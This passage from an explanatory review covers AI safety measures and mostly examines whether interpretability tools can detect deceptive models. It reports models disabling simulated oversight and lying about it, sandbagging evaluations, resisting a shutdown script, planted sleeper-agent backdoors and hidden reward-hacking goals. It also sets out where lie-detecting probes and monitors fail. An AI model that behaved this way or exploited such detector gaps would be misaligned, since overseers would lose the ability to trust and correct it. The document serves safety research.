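# AI safety measures once promoted as decisive, and how they have held up

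## What it means to call a safety measure decisive

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Researchers, company heads, officials and campaigners have proposed dozens of safety measures. Since 2022, people have made decisive claims about a handful of them, meaning claims that one measure, once in place, would settle most of the safety problem, or that it matters more than anything else anyone could do. These measures range from examining the inside of an AI model to halting development altogether, and judging the claims takes some knowledge of how developers make these models and what people fear from them.

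### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write prose and computer code, answer science questions and operate software, whereas older systems did one job each. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a frontier model in stages.

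Developers first collect and clean a vast set of examples, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of these examples. The model is a network of simple processing units, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them. These strengths are learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total amount of arithmetic used in training is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Post-training refines the model through further training on chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally, the developer adds an interface, filters and tools, and releases a product. Building a leading system from scratch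 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand in this process, so its makers cannot look up why it does what it does, as they could with an ordinary program. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, emphasized this in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, repeating a colleague's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built. The process also needs many scarce chips, which gives governments something physical to control. That control weakens once a developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

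### The risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. The arguments over decisive measures mostly concern the first two.

Misuse means a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biological weapons are the other main worry. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make one.

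Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say this would require systems that are capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed with the access and permissions they need. Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others find the scenario implausible. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence was published before December 2025, so the judgment doesn't cover models released in 2026.

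Strategic deception is when a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that invents a court case by mistake doesn't meet this definition. In one laboratory example, experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on capability tests after experimenters told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. The definition covers only outputs and their effects, and doesn't assume anything about whether a model is conscious.

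Deception matters more than its place on a list of risks suggests, because most other safeguards depend on testing. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass an evaluation and still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the news outlet Transformer, Bengio said several such concerns had been purely theoretical a year earlier.

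### Who can act, and with what

Labs, the companies that train frontier models, have the most direct power because they hold the weights and decide what to test, what to release and when to stop. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. States can bind companies that would rather not act, and they have begun to intervene in individual releases. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. Campaigners have neither the weights nor legal authority, so they have to persuade labs or states to act.

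Whether a lab, a state or a campaign applies an AI safety measure affects how much harm it can do as well as how widely it applies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls voluntary action by companies an easy choice. He expects government action to be necessary too, but warns that it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right.

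Five levers have drawn the largest claims:

- Export controls, prominent since 2022, are government rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, here AI chips and the machines that make them, and their main target is China.
- A pause, which an open letter put on the public agenda in March 2023, is a temporary halt to training more capable models.
- Voluntary commitments, which became prominent in the summer of 2023 when leading companies made safety pledges at the White House, are public promises that no law enforces.
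- Compute thresholds, which entered US policy in the autumn of 2023, are figures for training compute above which legal duties apply to the developer.
- Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field is older than the other four levers, but the argument over whether it could catch a deceptive model came to a head in 2025.

### Useful, necessary, sufficient

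A person who recommends one of these measures may be making any of several claims. The mildest is that the measure is useful, meaning that it lowers risk, other things being equal. A stronger claim is that it is necessary, so that no combination of other measures would be enough without it. The strongest claims are that it is sufficient, meaning that it solves most of the problem almost regardless of what else happens, or that it is the most important measure available.

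A safety measure may be called decisive because it is sufficient or because it is the most important one available, and people tend to blur these two quite different claims in public argument. If the best available measure removes a fifth of the risk and every other measure removes less, the best one is the most important, but using it alone leaves four fifths of the risk.

A single success without a measure refutes the claim that it is necessary, and a single serious failure with the measure fully in force refutes the claim that it is sufficient. The claim that a measure is useful is much harder to refute, because a measure can help a little and still leave a disaster possible. Advocates can therefore easily fall back on that claim when a stronger one has failed.

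The argument for chip export controls shows how a claim that a measure is necessary can become a claim that it is the most important one. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, many people asked whether the controls still made sense. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that only well-enforced controls could keep China from acquiring millions of chips. He concluded that the controls are "therefore the most important determinant" of whether only the United States and its allies will have very powerful AI. That conclusion requires more than the claim that controls are necessary to keep the chips from China. It also requires the premise that the number of chips affects the outcome more than talent, algorithms or government policy.

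Amodei defends part of that premise by arguing that companies use every gain in efficiency to train smarter models, so demand for chips keeps rising. He does not claim that the controls are enough, and he acknowledges that American companies must still build better models and that a lead might not last. But a reader who remembers only "most important determinant" can easily conclude that the matter is settled as long as the controls hold.

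Even expert readers inflate claims in this way. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues against the view that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception in advanced AI. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had Amodei's April 2025 essay in mind, but he later added a correction saying that, on closer reading, the essay did not explicitly go that far. Amodei had called progress in the field "not an all-or-nothing matter". Nanda now distinguishes the claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards from the stronger claim that it is the only realistic path. He no longer believes either, though he still thinks the research is worth funding as one part of a portfolio.

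Critics of safety measures also overstate, sometimes deliberately. The computer scientist Boaz Barak holds that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). His *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) warns readers that it states its points in their strongest form. Few specialists claim outright that any one technique is sufficient. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) write that researchers increasingly concede that no single technique guarantees safety.

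### Questions to put to each measure

Whether a decisive claim has held up depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What did proponents claim, who were they, and how strongly did they put it at the time, hedges included?
2. By what chain of steps would the measure reduce the risk?
3. Did anyone try it?
4. Did it meet its narrow aim, the thing it directly sets out to do?
5. Did it meet the larger aim, a real reduction in the risk that motivated it?

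In Amodei's April 2025 essay, export controls and interpretability are parts of one plan. The controls must hold, they must give democracies a lead of a year or two, those countries must spend part of that lead on going slower, and interpretability must mature in the time gained. The plan also depends on a fifth step, in which labs act on what they learn from the new tools. The probability that the whole plan works is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If every step had an 80% chance, the plan would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵), so being fairly confident in each step doesn't justify confidence in the whole plan. The 80% is only an illustration, and export controls and interpretability could each also help in other ways.

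A measure can easily achieve its narrow aim without achieving its larger one. A classifier may correctly flag lies in a laboratory test, its narrow aim, while nobody uses it to decide whether to release a model. People also disagree about what the narrow aim was. After reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, Amodei said he did not believe the export controls were ever meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that what mattered was millions. Someone who thought the goal was to keep all such chips out of China would say the same number showed failure. It is fairest to judge a measure by an aim that its proponents wrote down before the result was known.

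A measure can then fall short of the claim in four ways.

- Never adopted: nobody with the power to apply it does so. This reveals a good deal about politics and very little about whether the measure would have worked.
- Adopted but circumvented: the rule or safeguard exists and someone gets round it. Users of AI products do this when they rephrase a forbidden request or break it into harmless-looking pieces. The model can do it too, by exploiting a loophole in its own evaluation.
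- Adopted but abandoned: the people who put the measure in place weaken or drop it. Bengio and colleagues note that competitive pressure may push companies to cut back on safeguards that cost money or time.
- Working as designed without reaching the main risk: a filter on one company's service may block every dangerous request it receives and do nothing about a model whose weights anyone can download and run elsewhere.

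These failures call for different remedies. Better enforcement may fix a measure that people circumvent, but it does not help one that works perfectly on the wrong target. A single measure can also fail in different ways in different countries or at different times.

### The limits of hindsight

The people who promoted these measures did not know how they would turn out. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. A proposal that failed may still have been a sensible bet when it was made, so criticism from the time deserves more weight than criticism that came later. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake and some of the proposed compute thresholds too low. He says he made both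 criticisms at the time, which readers can check.

The deadlines for some of these claims have not yet passed. Anthropic set a goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and in April 2025 Amodei bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The evidence available in December 2026 can show whether the work is on course, but not that either target has been missed.

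The choice of cases also introduces bias. These five measures are famous partly because people made large claims for them, and large claims are the most likely to disappoint. Less prominent measures that worked, or that nobody oversold, do not get this kind of review. The five cases can show how a claim of decisiveness goes wrong, but not how often safety measures fail in general.

The missing counterfactual is the hardest of these problems. Nobody can observe how the years since 2022 would have gone without export controls, or with a six-month pause in 2023. If a Chinese lab trails an American one, the controls may be the reason, or the gap might have existed anyway. If a company tests a model before release, it may be keeping a promise or doing what it had already planned. Comparing companies, countries or periods helps a little, but they also differ in many other ways. Such comparisons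 are impossible for the gravest risk, irreversible loss of control, because it has not occurred with or without these measures. Its absence so far is therefore not evidence for or against any of the five.

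## Interpretability: the plan to find deception by looking inside the model

The hope of detecting deception by looking inside a model rests mostly on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks part by part. Its researchers have an advantage over brain scientists. As Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025, they can see every weight and every intermediate number, and they can rerun the network with a single part changed, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

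### The promise

Researchers had proposed using interpretability to find deception well before Amodei took up the idea. Nanda listed 20 ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, and the fourth was "auditing for deception". He considered this much less demanding than auditing a whole model, and thought that people might manage it by working out what random parts of a model do. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, was less hopeful. He ranked interpretability techniques in eight levels, and only the top two offered some means of combating deception. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, quotes both men and puts the field at level two at the time.

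By April 2025, Anthropic had set 2027 as its target for detecting deception by looking inside models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that recent results made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He argues that talking to a model is a weak test because a deceptive model can tell evaluators whatever they want to hear. He compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may get an informative reply but not one anybody should rely on. It looks much harder for a model to fake the computation that produces an answer than to fake the answer itself.

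Amodei imagined a routine "brain scan" for new models. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor repeats an MRI to see whether a treatment is working. This only works if the scan stays independent of the training, because a model rewarded for clean scans may learn to produce them and still deceive. Amodei therefore advises against training on interpretability results, and against consulting them too often during a training run.

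He also thought interpretability was the most likely way to prove that the danger is real. He believed nobody had yet found a model with a general intention to deceive people for power, and that looking inside a model might reveal one doing so. He added in a footnote that he did not mean interpretability was the only way to reduce risk, and he conceded in the main text that a gap remained between identifying a model's concepts and making anyone safer.

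### Three ways to look inside

A language model breaks text into small pieces, roughly words, and passes them through dozens of layers of processing. At each layer, the model's working state for each piece is a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation vector and written here as h.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading it. To build one for lies, a researcher collects honest statements and lies, runs the model on all of them and records h at one layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, so that the formula

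score = w·h + b

gives positive scores for lies and negative scores for honest statements as often as possible. The dot means that each number in h is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up.

Suppose h had only three numbers and the procedure had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a statement with h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.8, which is above the cutoff of zero, so the probe flags a lie. For another with h = (0.3, 0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.9, so the probe does not flag it. Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more lies, and lowering it would do the reverse.

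A probe takes very little compute to run, but somebody has to supply labelled examples of lies and honest statements, and the fitting procedure will use any difference that separates the two groups. If most of the lies are about geography, the probe may learn to detect geography instead. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique", but they have outperformed much more sophisticated ones.

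A probe can only test for something its maker has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders came out of a more ambitious project to list everything a model represents. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) explained why they didn't base this list on neurons, the network's individual processing units. Many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model called Inception v1, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

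A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It works in three steps.

1. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative.
2. A decoder rebuilds an approximation of h, written ĥ, by taking one fixed direction per feature, multiplying it by that feature's strength and adding up the results.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the quantity |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible.

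The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when features are active, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

A small example, with h = (3, 4) and λ = 1, shows why the penalty helps. One feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild h exactly with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5. Two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) need strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. Training therefore favors the explanation with one feature. But the penalty also distorts the result. Reducing the single feature's strength from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by 0.5, so the autoencoder understates how active its features are. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposed a design that reduces such biases.

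Researchers or another AI model label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. When researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote and did not merely coincide with it.

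In March 2025, Anthropic described circuit tracing, a method that tries to show how a model gets from a question to an answer. A list of active features doesn't explain this. For a single prompt, researchers record the active features and calculate how much each one raised or lowered later features and the probability of the final word. They then discard the weak links to get a diagram of the computation. To check the diagram, they suppress a feature in the model and see whether the answer changes as expected.

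Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". If this is right, suppressing "Texas" should stop the model from answering "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, but got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei acknowledged that researchers had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects a model to contain.

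### DeepMind's negative result

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. The team built its detectors with one set of jailbreaks and then tested them on different ones. It expected autoencoders to work well on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

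The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that relied on the single best autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector that combined about 20 features fit them and handled similar requests, but did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. The linear probe also got worse when the team ran it on the autoencoder's reconstruction of h instead of h itself, apparently because the reconstruction had lost information that the task required.

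The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reported much the same. Autoencoders at first seemed better at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods then matched them. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, members of that project admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that the gains kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good simple method to compare against. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent.

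DeepMind's test was about malicious users, not deceptive models. It also suited probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they may still be worth using when an investigator has no idea what is wrong with a model. Anthropic has kept using them, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe them as a valuable tool.

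*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader change of direction by the DeepMind team by the end of 2025, away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards tasks on which researchers can measure whether a method helps. One of its examples came from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises tests, where adding a chosen direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

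Sometimes the team did not need to look inside a model to explain its behaviour. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that had interfered with a script for shutting it down, which looked like self-preservation. A colleague read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and found that it was treating shutdown as an obstacle to the maths problems it had been told to finish. When the colleague added a line to the prompt saying that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero.

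### Why a clean scan proves little

In a May 2025 essay, Nanda criticised interpretability as a whole, not just individual tools. He accepted that a deceptive model can fake its outputs, but he objected that people dismiss behavioural tests for this reason without asking whether interpretability has problems just as bad, which he thought it did.

Interpretability tools make errors. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the model's activations perfectly, it misses some features, and researchers can misread the ones it finds. Nanda suspects that models combine some clean structure with a huge, messy collection of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that deception would belong to the clean part, but says he can't be sure.

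Researchers also have no direct way to check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. They can test a probe for lies on statements they know to be false, but nobody has a correct list of a model's features to compare with the autoencoder's list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), published nearly a year after Nanda's essay, identifies this as an open problem. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as low reconstruction error or labels that sound sensible, but an autoencoder can do well on both without having found the concepts that the model uses.

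The hardest task is to show that deception is absent. Finding a deceptive circuit would be evidence of deception, but failing to find one could mean that none exists or that the search missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether 99% would be enough.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and a scan catches 90% of deceptive models with no false alarms. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%. That is a big improvement, and Nanda thinks that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". But the scan still misses one deceptive model in ten, whereas his rough idea of high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers would also have measured the 90% rate on models they already understood, so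 it might not hold for a new model that deceives in a different way.

Much of this was familiar from 2023. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, whose author admits to deliberately overstating some claims, disputes the idea that people could make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. The danger lies in abilities such as hacking or manipulating people, which come from many harmless-looking parts working together.

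The critique also borrows an argument from Hubinger. Nanda's objections are about how well researchers can read a model's computation, but Hubinger's argument would hold even if the tools were perfect. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power has no reason to be planning for one, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for the jungle. It may behave well because that usually benefits it when someone is watching. A complete and accurate scan would then find no deceptive thoughts, because the model had not yet had any, and the model might still turn on its overseers when the opportunity came.

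The 2023 critic predicted that if DeepMind ever found deception in a model, it would probably be through ordinary prompting. The team in the shutdown investigation did rely largely on prompting, but found that the model was confused rather than deceptive. The critique began as a reply to Nanda's list of 20 reasons, and by 2025 Nanda had come to agree with much of it. He told Wiblin that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

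He wrote in his essay that the claim that interpretability will never be truly reliable was a forecast about human researchers, and he said he could not reason well about what would happen once large numbers of capable AI systems joined the research. That qualification matters more now, because AI agents did much of the work in the neuron studies of autumn 2026.

### Back to single neurons

In January 2026, those who still want to understand whole models found new support in research on neurons, which much of the field had given up on. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers could therefore trace circuits in the original network without building a second one to interpret it.

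On 15 October, Nick Cammarata drew public attention by arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce that evidence. He now believes that the famous cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things do so because their original meaning branched out during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

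Cammarata's preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and called each a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different tests, so they are not directly comparable, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the old model from the 2023 project. Cammarata re-examined 500 of its neurons, chosen at random, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four points either way. The bigger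 uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, and Cammarata warns against putting much weight on any single score.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study of a newer Qwen model, reported more careful measurements. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main processing units on every run, its error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. From a neuron's description, a second AI model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This result is weaker than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart than text on a similar subject. The team also reports that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

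Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, apparently unrelated subjects, because it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so people could still interpret them.

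Readable neurons help researchers who want to map a whole network. Cammarata argues that the map gets easier to complete as it grows, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing. He thinks mapping the whole network may even be easier than searching for deception directly. He suggests that "deception" is only a starting label for behaviour that probably has finer components nobody can name in advance. He also raises the idea that studying neurons might be most of what the field needs, but calls it "highly speculative". The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* goes further, though it allows that Cammarata may be wrong. It describes what solved interpretability could offer, including a near-perfect scan that runs all the time and catches deception as it happens.

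Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and thought that Cammarata was too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also argued that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers could know what each one means without knowing what every combination does, and there are far too many combinations to check. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questioned how far the findings extend beyond the prompts that researchers studied. This matters for deception because a model may deceive only in situations that nobody thought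 to include.

Anthropic's practical tests had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Simple trained detectors had also done better in DeepMind's tests. The neurons needed no labelled examples, which would be valuable for detecting deception, since researchers have few confirmed cases to learn from. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered on purpose, for instance by adding a backdoor, a trigger that switches on different behaviour. The researchers could check the auditor's answers because they knew what they had planted, but nobody could do that for a model that had picked up deception during ordinary training.

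## Interpretability: what tests for lying and hidden goals have caught

Most tests of lie detectors use models that researchers have told or trained to deceive, so that they know which replies are lies. The best-known test is from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using simple examples of honest and deceptive statements. They then tried the probe on more realistic situations, including one in which the model trades shares on inside information and hides this from its manager.

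The probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the cutoff so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. They still thought this was too weak for a robust defence.

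### Planted backdoors and hidden goals

A year earlier, in April 2024, Anthropic had reported similar success with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then write insecure code or insult the user. Its researchers built a detector by recording a model's activity when it answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, recording it again when it answered no, and taking the difference. The detector contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, but its AUROC was above 0.99. The researchers attributed this to the models representing very prominently whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. They left open whether the method would work as well on a model that became deceptive without such training.

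A hidden goal is harder to find than a backdoor because investigators don't know what they are looking for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that reward models during training, and to conceal this. It then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded by using sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

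*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools more clearly, using 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with whatever tools the experimenters allow. The agent did best with tools that helped it question a model from the outside. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that an internal tool can produce informative output without helping an auditing agent reach the right answer. Its agent had 15 turns to find a planted bias, and each request for an internal readout used up two of them.

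Questioning a model without examining its internals worked best when the model revealed its bias. In *How to train your model organism*, the agent's success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias. Internal tools should be most valuable for models that never mention their goal, so a benchmark made up mostly of models that do will tend to understate the tools' value.

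### Outside tests of lie detectors

The strongest outside check on probes, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026), tested detectors on the Llama model Apollo had used and three other open models. The test material came from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that the models had written themselves. A lie here means a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

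In the hardest part of the collection, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier questioning showed that it does. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama's replies, so it usually scored honest replies higher than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the replies roughly correctly, but at a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it flagged none of these lies.

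Good scores on this material can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowing the answer has an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, where every reply in both groups was the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these replies, their three main detectors built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better for Llama than detectors that used random directions.

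For another detector, the team compared a model's activity on questions it could answer with its activity on questions nobody could, and put the same scripted denial after both. The detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the last. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal lies that its words alone cannot, though not yet reliably.

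When the team set cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of the six detectors it compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Part of the gap between this and Apollo's 95–99% arises because Apollo set its cutoff on ordinary chat, while the team used honest replies from situations that invite lying, which look much more like lies. A monitor would have to handle both kinds of honest reply.

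*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested many probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Apollo's work. It argues for matching the probe to the kind of deception. To estimate how much this could help, it ran every probe on each set and reported the best one. This estimate is an upper limit, because someone monitoring a model in use doesn't know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

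A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most falsified records when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure, some of which had falsified results. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified records at a cutoff that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a cutoff that flagged 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used the internal activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same records. The result shows that a second model's activity can reveal signs of falsification in a text, which is useful, but the study did not examine the internal activity of the agents that falsified the results.

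### What false alarms mean for rare lies

Even a detector as good as Apollo's would produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies and flag 9,999 honest replies, or about 105 false alarms for each lie caught. An alarm would raise the chance that a reply is deceptive from 0.01% to about 0.9%. At 47%, the best catch rate in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison, there would be about 213 false alarms for each lie caught, and the detector would miss most of the lies.

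Catching more lies would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise about 100 false alarms for each lie. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce that to about one false alarm per lie.

This makes a probe useful for monitoring only as a first filter. It takes little enough compute to run on every reply, and a slower, more careful check can then examine the 1% it flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 90 lies and 100 false alarms would remain from the original million replies. But the two checks may easily make the same mistakes, for example if both react to any text about lying.

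Auditing a single model is a different problem, because the auditor wants to know whether the model deceives at all and can pool evidence from many replies. If the model lies in half of its replies to 100 well-chosen questions, the detector will flag about 48 replies, compared with one for an honest model, and the auditor will easily notice the difference. But if the model lies once in 10,000 replies, the share of flagged replies rises only from 1% to 1.0094%. The auditor would need about 4.5 million replies to distinguish this increase from chance at the usual standard of two standard errors, and would have to know the normal false-alarm rate exactly. An audit therefore depends heavily on finding the situations in which the model lies.

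### What Anthropic found in its own models

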